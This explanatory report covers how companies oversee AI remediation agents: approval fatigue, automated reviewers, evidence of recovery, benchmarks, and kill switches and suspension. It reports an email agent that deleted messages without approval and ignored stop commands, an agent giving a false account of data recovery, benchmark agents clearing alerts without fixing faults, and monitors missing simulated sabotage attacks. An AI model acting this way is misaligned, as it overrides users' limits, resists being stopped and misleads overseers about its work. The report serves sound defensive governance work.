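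Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the command in an ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

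The company had an interest in this result, since it was announcing that the automated reviewer would replace most prompts by default. The testers were also working in a test environment and had little to lose, so an SRE who will have to repair checkout personally would probably read more carefully. The decline over a session is more worrying for the shop, because there is no obvious reason SREs would be immune to it.

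Inattention has consequences outside experiments too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

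Sending a reviewer more approval requests can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who is reliable for the first 25 requests and then tires. When the system sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% did. The result depends on Turan's assumptions about fatigue and wasn't tested on people. It illustrates how asking an SRE to approve harmless restarts can make them more likely to miss a dangerous action, even if each approval takes only seconds. An attacker could exploit this by triggering many harmless requests and hiding a damaging one among them.

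*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that when approvals are a formality, an agent's real level of autonomy is higher than its official one. The shop's agent could be registered at L2 but operate at L3 without anyone having decided to promote it. The SRE who clicked "approve" would still be accountable for the result, even though the approval step did little to control the agent.

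The same work suggests ways to find out, such as measuring how long approvers take and how often they change or reject a proposal. A company can also send them deliberately wrong proposals, which the software blocks even if they are approved. The shop might try this once a month by proposing a rollback that should be rejected. If several SREs approve it, the likely cause is either the approval prompt itself or the number of prompts they receive.

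Even attentive approvers may become less able to judge an agent's actions. Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of AI systems erodes the skills needed for oversight, and they recommend rotating overseers and preserving their practical skills. For example, an SRE who has approved rollbacks for a year without performing one may not recognise a bad rollback plan.

### What would the shop gain by removing approval?

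The best published improvements in repair times come from tools that inform people. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that a tool that suggests a likely cause to the on-call engineer reduced mean time to mitigate, the average time it takes to stop an incident's harm, by 10% in a controlled comparison. Dashboards that gather the relevant evidence reduced it by roughly 44% for the incidents they cover. Both figures are Google's measurements of its own tools. The white paper gives no such figure for AI Operator, which itself acts on production.

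Krafton, the company behind the game *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, saw a larger change. TechTarget's *Datadog shops* reports that its mean time to repair fell from 53.5 minutes to 10.3, and its time to detect an incident from 8.8 minutes to 1.6. Krafton uses AI to help engineers investigate, but not to make repairs on its own. Its engineer Junghun Kim said the risk was too high because an AI could misjudge an incident and take a critical action that is hard to undo. He credited the improvement to the response process the company had built over nine years, not to "AI magic", so these figures don't isolate the effect of AI assistance either.

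If AI has already shortened the investigation, removing approval saves only the approver's response time. That may be under a minute during the day but could be ten minutes at 3 a.m. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how often the agent is wrong and how often the approver notices.

Suppose checkout is completely down, the approver takes ten minutes to respond, and a wrong repair would prolong the outage by an hour. Let *p* be the share of the agent's proposals that are wrong, and *c* the share of wrong proposals that the approver catches. Each approval adds ten minutes to the outage and prevents an average of 60 × *p* × *c* minutes. Approval therefore shortens outages on average only if *p* × *c* is greater than one sixth.

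Waiting for approval is worthwhile if the approver catches every mistake and more than one proposal in six is wrong. If the approver catches half the mistakes, the threshold rises to one in three. If the approver catches 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, waiting is never worthwhile, even if every proposal is wrong.

Approval is easier to justify when a mistake does lasting damage. If only 1% of proposals are wrong but each of those would destroy the order records, a ten-minute wait for the same inattentive approver is justified as long as losing the records is at least as bad as five days of outage. The shop might well consider it worse. This supports keeping approval for actions that nobody can undo and dropping it sooner for ones that the shop can reverse quickly.

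### When people can't review fast enough

Some companies argue that approving each action individually will not remain workable. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect AI to increase the volume of code changes fourfold to tenfold, and say line-by-line review would cause fatigue and rubber-stamping. They want people to review designs, intentions and policies instead. For the shop, that would mean approving the rules under which the agent may roll back checkout, rather than each rollback. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that overloaded review can stop working long before a visible failure reveals it.

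Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, describes making this change in its own operations. In 2025 its agents began to respond first to low-risk requests, and the company soon wondered whether reviewers were still checking the output or simply approving it. By September 2026 it had adopted a design in which agents either repair a fault or escalate it, and people no longer routinely intervene in individual tasks. Thoughtworks publishes no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the new design is safer than the earlier human review.

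*Deploy, Calibrate, Monitor, Heal* (2026) reports 300 successful runs by an agent that maintains a search system without human approval. This is also weak evidence, because the figure counts only successes and the agent's loop repeats every five minutes, so 300 runs could cover little more than a day.

The case against having people approve every action is strong, but automated reviewers also make mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier tests, its reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. Anthropic has the most striking evidence against human approval and a commercial reason to promote automated review. Even so, it advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves, and rolling back a shop's checkout is surely one.

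The effect on other people matters too. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer named Kai, who lets the automated reviewer handle all his own coding but checks each step himself when the work affects other teams. The shop could likewise require approval for any repair that might affect the payments service or the stock database.

Moving approval from actions to rules also makes the rules riskier to change. Thoughtworks says that risk then concentrates in the systems that govern the agents, including their approval gates. If one engineer at the shop can edit the rule for rollbacks, that engineer effectively decides every rollback in advance. A second person should have to approve the edit, during working hours.

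## What counts as evidence of recovery, and who judges it?

The shop needs evidence at two points, whoever approves the 3 a.m. rollback. Before the agent acts, someone must show that the shop can undo the agent's effects, and afterwards that checkout is sound again. Evidence of one is weak evidence of the other. The shop may be able to reverse a traffic shift within seconds without knowing whether the shift helped. Checkout may also recover fully after an agent deletes a damaged table, even though nobody could have restored the table if the deletion had made things worse.

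### Can the shop undo it?

An undo command doesn't guarantee a return to the earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever acts can already write that state back without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A log of the agent's changes might meet only the first of the three requirements. Restoring a backup cannot undo emails that the checkout system has already sent telling customers their orders are cancelled.

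Waghmare and Sufi also sorted 536 tools that agents use into five classes of reversibility. They placed 203 above the lowest class, and 115 of those in the highest, which covers disclosures to outsiders. These labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 tools with AI assistance, he agreed with the draft on only 75 and rated nearly all the others more strictly. If one of the two people who devised the classes disagrees with the draft this often, the shop can't expect its SREs and agent owner to agree on what "reversible" means unless someone has the right to define it.

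Other people's later work is a common obstacle to undoing an agent's change. In small tests on artificial files, Waghmare and Sufi let a second writer change a file after an agent had edited it, then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy erased the second writer's work. Merging the versions kept that work if the changes were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping changes for someone to resolve. Similarly, restoring checkout's order database to its 2:20 a.m. copy would erase every order since then. That might be acceptable at 2:25 a.m., but by 9 a.m. it could do more harm than the original fault.

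If the shop can't restore the exact earlier state, it can compensate, for example by refunding a wrong charge. Tallam proposes that the software record committed effects so that a rollback can trigger a compensating action for each. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that compensation can fail, and that retrying blindly after an unclear response creates duplicates. If the payments service doesn't answer a refund request, the agent should check whether the refund went through before sending another. Few agents can do much of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback the rarest capability it examined and finds that the ability to undo external effects, such as payments, is even rarer.

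Backups need testing too. *Disaster Planning* (Robinson, Noonan and colleagues), a chapter of Google's book on security and reliability, recommends periodic restore drills to check that the equipment, software and procedures work. The shop could restore last night's orders to a separate system, compare the totals, place a test order and record how long this takes. The agent should have no permission to delete or alter the backups, since PocketOS lost its backups along with its database. The shop should also keep some backups for a long time. The chapter gives an industry average of about 200 days to detect an intrusion, so a shop with only 30 days of backups might have no copy from before the attackers got in.

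### What 60 clean rollbacks show

Suppose the SREs rehearse the checkout rollback 60 times and it works every time. If the true failure rate is *p* and the rehearsals are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is close to 3/*n* unless *n* is small. For 60 rehearsals, the bound is about 5%. Even if one rollback in 20 failed, the SREs would still have nearly a 5% chance of seeing 60 successes.

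The table assumes one rehearsal a night and two real rollbacks a month.

| Clean rehearsals | Time needed | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failed real rollbacks at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 days | 26% | One every two months |
| 60 | Two months | 5% | One every ten months |
| 300 | Ten months | 1% | One every four years |
| 3,000 | Eight years | 0.1% | One every 42 years |

A single failure among the 60 would raise the bound to about 8%. The SREs should dismiss it as a fault in the test environment and report 59 clean rehearsals only if they can show that the same fault couldn't happen in production.

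Rehearsals are rarely independent. If the SREs test six pairs of versions ten times each, and the repetitions always give the same result, they have only six separate pieces of evidence. The upper bound is then about 39%. Software also changes during a long series of tests, so after 300 nightly rehearsals, the first ones may concern a database design the shop no longer uses.

Rehearsals also usually differ from real incidents. A team normally rehearses on a quiet system with a small database, and often rolls back a new version minutes after installing it. At 3 a.m., the new version has been writing records for 40 minutes and other parts of the network are failing. Rehearsals without such records can't show whether the old version can read them, however many the team runs. One test in which the new version writes some orders and the old version tries to read them could mostly answer that question.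 The shop should require that test before every release that changes how checkout stores orders.

### Agents that undo their own actions

Some researchers have built undo into the agent itself. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a repair system with separate agents for detecting, diagnosing, repairing and undoing. Its safety condition, "transactional no-regression", requires that no completed repair leave the system worse than it was when the fault was detected. The system scores the severity of a state *s* as

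μ(*s*) = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*V* + *w*₃*L*

where *A* is the number of alerts, *V* the number of broken service commitments and *L* the number of unhealthy machines. The weights are positive, and a complete outage has infinite severity. A repair then proceeds as follows:

1. The system records the current state and its severity.
2. The repair agent runs a plan of at most 20 commands.
3. The system measures the severity again.
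4. If the severity is no higher than before, the system keeps the changes. Otherwise, the undo agent reverses them all.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs a faulty software image and severity rises from 15 to 30, so the system undoes the change and severity returns to 15. In another, severity rises from 12 to 18 while the agent moves work off a machine. It then falls to 9, and the system keeps the result.

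The guarantee depends on undo restoring the earlier state exactly. STRATUS therefore refuses actions it can't reverse or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains hard when an application has its own internal state or deals with outside systems, both of which are true of checkout.

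Undoing failed repairs made a large difference in tests of STRATUS. Using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, STRATUS repaired nine of 13 simulated faults. It repaired only three when it could try again without undoing its earlier attempts, and two when it could try just one plan. Thirteen faults is a small sample, but the result makes sense because each failed repair can leave a harder problem for the next attempt.

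The condition would protect the shop less than the word "guarantee" suggests. While severity rises from 12 to 18, STRATUS hides the intermediate states from its other agents, but customers still experience them. STRATUS lets only one of its agents change the system at a time, but customers can still place orders that an undo might erase. The severity score also doesn't account for wrong data, so if the rollback clears three alerts but the old version ignores 40 minutes of orders, severity falls and STRATUS keeps the change.

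### Why a cleared alert is weak evidence

Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that Google's AI Operator waits for a set period after a repair, then checks whether the incident is over. If the alert has cleared, its loop ends; otherwise, it investigates again. Actus, the separate control layer, also polls the infrastructure to check that the repair succeeded. This second check is valuable, but it could confirm that servers are running the old version without showing that customers can pay.

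An alert usually tests one symptom, and the symptom can disappear while the harm continues. At the shop, this could happen in several ways:

- The payment page stops loading, so few requests reach checkout and few of them fail.
- The old version processes new payments correctly but can't read the records from 2:20 to 3 a.m., so customers who paid then never receive their goods.
- Failed payments wait in a queue, and checkout processes them when it recovers. Customers who had already tried again pay twice.
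- The agent changes a setting only in the running program, so the fault returns at the next restart. *InfraBench* (2026), a set of infrastructure tests for agents, gives a similar example of a reachable service whose configuration is still volatile.
- The agent closes the alert without repairing anything.

Some faults also return under load. *SREGym* includes a hotel-booking application whose requests time out after 50 milliseconds and retry up to 30 times. A brief shortage of computing power makes the requests time out and retry together, and the retries keep the application overloaded after the shortage ends. If checkout had the same settings, restarting it might clear the queue and the alert, but another brief shortage could overload it again.

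An alert can also clear by itself, and if it does, the agent deserves no credit for the recovery. This matters when the shop uses past repairs to decide whether to promote the agent. *SRE-Marathon* counts a repair only if the agent finishes it before the test software removes the fault.

The right waiting period depends on traffic. Checkout's SLO allows 0.1% of requests to fail, so by the same 3/*n* rule, the shop needs about 3,000 clean requests to be reasonably confident that the failure rate is below that. Those take 13 minutes to arrive at average traffic, but more than two hours at 3 a.m., when traffic is a tenth of the average. A fixed three-minute wait at that hour would cover about 70 requests, and even if all of them succeeded, the failure rate could plausibly be 4%. Test payments can make up some of the shortfall, but they may miss a fault that affects only real customers.

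Customers' reports can reveal harm that no alert covers. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe Detectr, a Google system that uses AI to group complaints from social media, support tickets and forums into reports of possible outages. They credit it with reducing the impact of outages on customers by hundreds of hours in total. The shop could also use this kind of signal after a repair. If customers keep complaining that they can't pay, the SREs should doubt that the cleared alert means the service has recovered. However, complaints arrive late, and few people will write one at 3 a.m.

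### What benchmarks accept as a fix

Researchers who test repair agents also have to decide when a fault is fixed. AIOpsLab, which *RIVA* (2026) describes as an open-source framework from Microsoft Research, deploys small applications, generates traffic and introduces faults for agents to find and repair. ITBench does something similar for a range of IT tasks. More recent benchmarks have stricter tests of success. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these benchmarks and adds a new one.

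| Benchmark | What counts as a fix | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | Every service is up | STRATUS fixed 9 of 13 faults |
| ITBench | The alert clears | STRATUS fixed 9 of 18 faults |
| SREGym | The fault is gone, and user requests and system components are healthy | Agents fixed 40% to 79% of faults |
| SRE-Marathon | The symptom disappears and stays away, or the faulty component is verifiably corrected | Best overall score of 41.3 out of 100, which also covers diagnosis |
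| Incident-Arena | The service handles fresh traffic, the repair survives a restart or a repeat of the trigger, data are intact, and the agent stayed within its limits | The best agent passed 64.3% of trials |

The scores aren't comparable, because the faults, models and dates differ. The definitions of a fix matter more here. For example, in eight ITBench problems, STRATUS succeeded by restarting the failing parts one by one, because the artificial fault didn't return after a restart. Chen and colleagues admit that this may not work in reality, where a wrong setting usually survives a restart. Without those eight, STRATUS would have about one success instead of nine. *SREGym*, which comes from an overlapping team, reports that a simple restart loop can "solve" eight of the 18 problems by clearing the alert while leaving the defect in place.

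Success on familiar faults can also overstate how well an agent handles new ones. On SREGym problems taken from the older benchmarks, Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 61% of the faults. On types of failure new to SREGym, such as disk errors and retry storms, it managed 28%. Two other agents fell from 64% to 18% and from 58% to 15%. Only 13 problems were of the new types, and none of these results covers the latest models. Still, the shop shouldn't expect an agent's record on bad releases to carry over to failing disks.

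Incident-Arena comes closest to the evidence the shop needs. Its 20 tasks use full-scale business applications, including an online shop. After the agent stops, the test software measures errors, delays and completed work for three minutes under continuing traffic. It then restarts the service or repeats whatever triggered the fault, and checks that the repair holds. An agent also fails if it damages protected data or takes a shortcut such as emptying a queue. An agent could pass ITBench by discarding a queue of unpaid orders if that cleared the alert.

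Fu and colleagues test their checks as well as the agents, by confirming that a known good repair passes and that doing nothing fails. The shop could do the same by running its recovery checks on a healthy test copy of checkout and on a deliberately broken one. If the broken copy passes, the checks would probably miss the same fault in production.

Fu and colleagues also cite two results on whether repairs are safe. In R2Act, between 40% and 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action. In DBA-Bench, human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system. Databases may be a particularly hard case, but the shop keeps its orders in a database.

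### Should the agent judge its own repair?

An agent shouldn't be the only judge of whether its own action worked, mainly because a mistake in its diagnosis can also spoil its check. If it wrongly blames a checkout failure on a slow database, it may speed up the database, see fast queries and conclude that checkout has recovered. Replit's agent also gave Lemkin a false account of whether he could recover his data. Papapanagiotou and colleagues apply a similar rule to software development at Google, where the agent that writes code must be isolated from the one that defines its tests.

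A second agent that uses the same model as the repair agent and reads its explanation may repeat its error, so a second agent isn't automatically an independent check. Someone outside the repair agent's team should write the check, using evidence that the agent can't change, such as payment records it can only read. The agent's owner benefits from a high success rate, so they shouldn't control how the shop counts successes.

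The agent's own checks are still useful. In the SREGym tests without added noise, STRATUS averaged 3.8 repair attempts when its diagnosis was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. In many cases, its checks evidently detected that the fault was still there, and it tried another repair. The shop can therefore let the agent's own check keep an incident open, but require other evidence to close it.

Independent checks can slow recovery, and at average traffic the shop loses about 231 checkouts for each minute of a full outage. A five-minute test before the rollback could therefore mean nearly 1,160 more lost checkouts. This is a strong reason to run such tests before each release rather than start them during an outage. If the SREs had tested at 2 a.m. whether the old version could read the new records, the agent would already have had the answer at 3 a.m.

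Checks after the repair disrupt customers much less, because checkout is available while the SREs finish verifying the repair. Only decisions that depend on the result have to wait, such as closing the incident or deleting the copy the shop would need to undo the repair. The shop can mark checkout as "restored" when payments work and "recovered" when the slower checks have passed.

But someone may have to stay awake for those checks, and a long check after every restart of a single instance would waste people's time. For small, reversible actions, a check by separate software should be enough. A person should examine the evidence when the agent has changed stored data or affected another team's service, or when the automated checks disagree.

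### Proof before an irreversible act

Evidence has to come before an act that nobody can undo. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) proposes that an agent should have no power to carry out such an act until outside systems have provided signed proof that it is safe. He compares this to a prescription for a controlled drug, which requires separate checks of the patient's record, possible drug interactions and the doctor's registration.

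Suppose the agent wants to convert checkout's order database permanently to a new format. Under his proposal, the process would work like this:

1. The agent declares what it wants to do. A central hub issues a random identifier for this request and lists the proofs it needs.
2. The agent asks each responsible system for its proof. The backup system might confirm a successful restore test, and the order system that the new copy contains every order.
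3. Each system signs its answer with its own secret key. The signature also covers the identifier and an expiry time.
4. The hub checks that every proof is present, genuine, current and meant for this request, then applies a fixed rule.
5. If the rule is satisfied, the hub performs the conversion or gives the agent a narrow permission to do it. It records the decision in a log that reveals later tampering.

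The agent can collect the proofs but can't forge them, because it doesn't have the keys. It also can't reuse last month's restore test, because that proof has a different identifier. The hub refuses if it receives no proof.

Salfeld-Nebgen has built a demonstration but reports no tests in a live system, and he acknowledges several limits. A signature shows which system made a claim, but not whether the claim is true. A backup system that tests only whether a file opens will sign a proof for a backup with half the orders missing. The facts may also change between the check and the action. A short expiry time shortens that gap, but customers could still place orders during it. Collecting the proofs also takes time, so the method suits a planned conversion better than an emergency rollback.

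The company must also decide which actions require proof of recovery and what proof is enough. Like access limits, this requirement should depend on an action's effect, so the shop should ask for proof before any action that would remove the last usable copy of its orders. It should also not let the agent's team run the systems that supply the proof.

### Who accepts the result?

SREs should usually set the standard of proof for rollbacks and recovery, because they know which faults tend to return. They should set it before an incident, when nobody is hurrying to finish. For checkout, the standard might require 3,000 clean payments, a match between payments and orders since 2:20 a.m., normal readings from the payments service and the stock database, and no old payments waiting in a queue. In a company without SREs, an experienced engineer from outside the agent's team could set the standard.

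The service owner should decide whether the result is good enough for users. If the checks find 50 orders that need repair by hand, the owner can decide whether to call checkout recovered anyway and contact those customers in the morning. They may accept a defect they know about, but they shouldn't skip the check for it, because a sale at six gives them a strong reason not to look. Owners of other affected services should judge their own systems the same way. The stock team, for example, would have to confirm that its stock levels are right.

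If anyone suspects a compromise, the security team must also accept the result. Robinson and colleagues advise agreeing on exit criteria, the conditions for declaring an incident over, and note that these may include completely mitigating security threats. The 3 a.m. rollback could meet every other standard and still reintroduce the vulnerability that attackers were using. Successful payments wouldn't show whether the attackers had returned or copied card numbers, so the security team would need to examine the access logs.

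The security team's refusal could keep the incident open without closing checkout, while engineers block the attackers' route or restore the security fix separately. Papapanagiotou and colleagues recommend feature flags, switches that turn off one piece of code without replacing the whole release. If the shop had put the faulty payment code behind such a switch, the agent could have turned that code off and left the security fix in place.

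## Who may suspend an agent, and who may restart it?

Suspension withdraws some or all of an agent's ability to act until an authorised person restores it. Suppose the 3 a.m. rollback fails its checks and the shop's remediation agent starts preparing another repair. The SRE wants to stop it, but the agent owner thinks the next attempt will work. If the SRE has the right to suspend the agent, they can do so without first persuading the owner. Restarting the agent is a separate decision, and fewer people should be able to make it.

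### Why more people should be able to stop than restart

Suspending an agent that is working properly usually does less harm than letting a faulty one keep running. If someone suspends a working agent on a quiet night, an engineer restarts a server by hand and the agent's other work waits until morning. If nobody suspends an agent that keeps sending half of the checkout traffic to the wrong region, the shop loses about 2,300 checkouts in 20 minutes.

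Giving more people the right to suspend an agent also makes a timely stop more likely. If five people each have an independent 30% chance of spotting a fault within ten minutes, there is an 83% chance that at least one of them will. The real figure would be lower because people watch the same dashboards. Monitoring software can also spot faults, but it misses some. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring for sabotage and misbehaviour on 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed the same half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

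Giving more people the power to restart an agent makes a mistaken restart more likely. If ten people can each restart it, it will be running again as soon as the most optimistic of them is satisfied, whatever the other nine think.

At the shop, the service owner, the SRE on call, the security team and the agent owner should therefore each be able to suspend the agent without anyone else's approval and without first proving that it is at fault. The incident commander should be able to do the same during an incident. They should all have to do it under their own names, because otherwise an attacker might suspend the agent just before damaging something the agent could repair.

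A company can also decide what happens when nobody is sure whether an alert is real. According to Gulf News, an Emirati newspaper, OpenAI says it should pause the relevant activity if responders don't establish within 30 minutes that one of its most severe monitoring alerts is false. The shop would need a much shorter deadline, since the bad traffic shift breaks almost 3,500 checkouts in half an hour.

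### When stopping does more harm

How readily people should stop an agent depends on the loss from each kind of mistake. Let *S* be the loss from stopping a sound agent, *C* the further loss from leaving a faulty one running, and *q* the chance that the agent is faulty. Stopping is better if *q* × *C* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *S*, so *q* must exceed *S* / (*S* + *C*). The figures below are invented but based on checkout's average traffic.

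| Situation | Checkouts lost by stopping a sound agent | Checkouts lost by leaving a faulty one running | Stop if the chance of a fault exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a quiet night, an engineer takes over routine restarts | 50 | 2,300 | 2% |
| In a full outage, an engineer needs 20 minutes to repair checkout, and a wrong repair by the agent adds an hour | 4,600 | 13,900 | 25% |
| An agent continuously distributes traffic, and checkout is down for 30 minutes without it. A fault breaks 5% of checkouts | 6,900 | 350 | Never |

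The rule should be reversed for the traffic agent. Only a few people who know how to take over its work should be able to halt it, and any SRE who finds it stopped should be able to restart it. An abrupt stop loses 6,900 checkouts even if the agent is faulty, so being certain of the fault wouldn't justify one. But the type of fault could matter. If the agent were sending customers to servers that charged them twice, closing checkout might do less harm than keeping it open.

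The shop can shrink this exception by preparing a fallback. If simple software could take over within a minute and split traffic in fixed proportions, a stop would lose only about 230 checkouts. Stopping would then be better whenever the SREs thought a fault was more than two-thirds likely. NHI Mgmt Group, an industry group for software identity, recommends deciding in advance what a team can pause, what it can narrow and what must keep running with fewer privileges. The service owner should make that decision with the SREs, because an agent owner has a reason to describe their agent as indispensable.

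### The email agent that kept deleting

Whoever has the right to stop an agent also needs a working way to do it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, connected her personal email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and to wait for her approval before acting. It started deleting them anyway. She twice told it to stop, in different words, but it carried on until she reached the Mac mini it was running on and ended its processes.

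"I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote of the agent that deleted her emails, as quoted in Ahmed's *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (2026). Her instruction to check with her first had worked on a small "toy" inbox before she ran the agent on her real one, which she called a "rookie mistake". OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

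Yue's instruction was probably lost through compaction. A language model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long task reaches that limit, the software condenses the earlier text. A large inbox would have reached the limit quickly, and the condensed version apparently left out Yue's instruction.

Compaction doesn't explain why her later messages failed. Commenters pointed out that OpenClaw had a built-in command, the single word "stop". OpenClaw's documentation now lists 20 English phrases, including "please stop" and "abort", that end a running task if sent as the whole message. If a similar rule applied in February, the model would have received any other wording as ordinary text to interpret. An SRE at 3 a.m. shouldn't have to remember the right phrase. The shop's stop control should act directly on the agent's processes and credentials, and people should be able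 to use it from a phone.

### What each kind of stop leaves running

A suspension can cover one action, one session, one credential, one agent or every agent. A narrower suspension disrupts less useful work but leaves the agent more ways to continue.

If an engineer cancels one action, such as a single traffic shift, the agent can still pursue the same aim another way. Cancelling also may not recall an instruction the agent has already sent. Gulf News gives the example of a payment, where the business would have to check whether the receiving system had completed it or could still stop it. If the shop's agent had sent 40 refund requests, someone would have to cancel them in the payments service.

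A session is one run of an agent on one task. Ending a session on the checkout service doesn't stop the agent's sessions on other services, and some of that session's own work may be running elsewhere. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a command that detaches a session so that it continues in the background. Another command divides a large change into 5 to 30 units and starts a background sub-agent to handle each one. Closing the window where the work began may therefore leave most of it running.

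Revoking one credential can remove the agent's access to the stock database while letting it continue to repair checkout, but the delay before this takes effect varies. In GDP Labs' agent management system, according to its *Agent Lifecycle* documentation, tokens already issued to an agent remain valid until they expire, even after the agent is suspended or permanently revoked with "the kill switch". If those tokens lasted an hour, as Azure's standard ones do, the agent could keep making changes for nearly an hour after being suspended.

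Okta, which sells identity software, tells administrators to stop an agent from obtaining new tokens by disabling the agent's record, the linked application and the authorisation server. Administrators must do this by hand because Okta's kill switch doesn't respond automatically to suspicious behaviour.

Suspending an agent should end all its sessions and block its identity everywhere, but the agents it has delegated work to may carry on. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, says this happens by default if sub-agents receive their instructions at the start and never check whether they should still be working. They also keep their credentials. Waxell has a commercial interest in the problem and the article gives no figures for how common it is, but the mechanism is plausible. A design from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lets administrators revoke every token in a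 chain of delegation, with the change reaching all systems in under 30 seconds. The organization would have to record which agent delegated work to which.

*Kill switches for autonomous AI agents* lists other ways an agent's activity can continue after someone suspends it. Blocking access to the model may not stop a script that is already running, and ending the process may not cancel a queued retry. Software that keeps services running may also restart the agent automatically. For these reasons, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises that emergency controls may have to restrict network access too.

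A full stop therefore takes several steps. NHI Mgmt Group puts the live session first and the credentials next, because an agent can retry or find a way around a partial revocation. For the shop's agent, the sequence might be:

1. End its running sessions and those of its sub-agents.
2. Revoke its credentials, including any right to renew them.
3. Disable the accounts and connections through which it could obtain new ones.
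4. Clear its queued jobs and prevent an automatic restart.
5. Ask each connected system which of its instructions are still in progress.

The person suspending the agent should save the logs and session state before they disappear, since whoever considers restarting it will need them. An SRE couldn't do all five steps by hand quickly enough, so one command should trigger at least the first four.

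### Google's Red Button

Google's SREs can suspend every agent at once. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe emergency "Red Button" controls in Actus, the layer that carries out the agents' repairs. These controls let SREs pause all agent actions in progress, block new ones, or revoke L3 rights across the fleet, which stops any agent from changing production without approval.

The three options leave production in different states. Suppose the shop's agent has returned half of the checkout servers to the old version when an SRE pauses it. Two versions are now writing records, and someone must finish the rollback or reverse it. Blocking only new actions would let the rollback finish, which is better only if the plan was sound. Revoking L3 rights lets the agents continue to investigate and propose repairs, but a person must approve every proposal. Google intends these controls for catastrophic,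 complex outages, when SREs have the least time to read proposals.

The button's main strength is that it sits in Actus, which executes the changes, so it works even if an agent's reasoning has gone badly wrong. It can't stop an action that reaches production by another route, which is one more reason to close those routes. Google also requires rate limits and circuit breakers for each agent, which should catch many runaway agents before anyone needs to stop the whole fleet. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how often SREs have pressed the button, or describe a matching rule for who may restore the agents' rights.

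### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Stock trading has used fast, autonomous software for much longer than IT operations has, and its best-known failure, at the American broker Knight Capital, shows what can happen when nobody knows when to shut the software down. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sets out what went wrong. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

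In July 2012, a Knight technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent the firm's orders to the market, but missed the eighth, which still held code Knight had stopped using in 2003. When trading opened on 1 August, a new type of order activated the old code. That code no longer registered when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. From 212 small customer orders, the system made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

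Knight's system was a conventional program, but the controls it lacked would matter for an AI agent too. Knight didn't compare the orders leaving the system with those entering it, which would have revealed the fault immediately. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Its main tool for monitoring risk depended on a person watching it, didn't display the limits, and ran late when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages.

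Senior staff saw Knight's positions growing when the market opened. They had no procedure for halting the system when it behaved abnormally and no supervisory procedures for responding to an incident. Knight relied mainly on its technology team, who looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. That activated the old code on those servers too and increased the losses.

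The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. They could have disconnected it without understanding the fault. If the losses built up evenly, disconnecting it after ten minutes would have saved Knight more than $350 million. The firm already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group, so it knew how to build them. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement case under a 2010 rule on controlling the risks of market access.

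### The EU's kill switch for trading firms

European law now requires trading firms to have what Knight lacked. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. It needs this information to cancel a single algorithm's orders.

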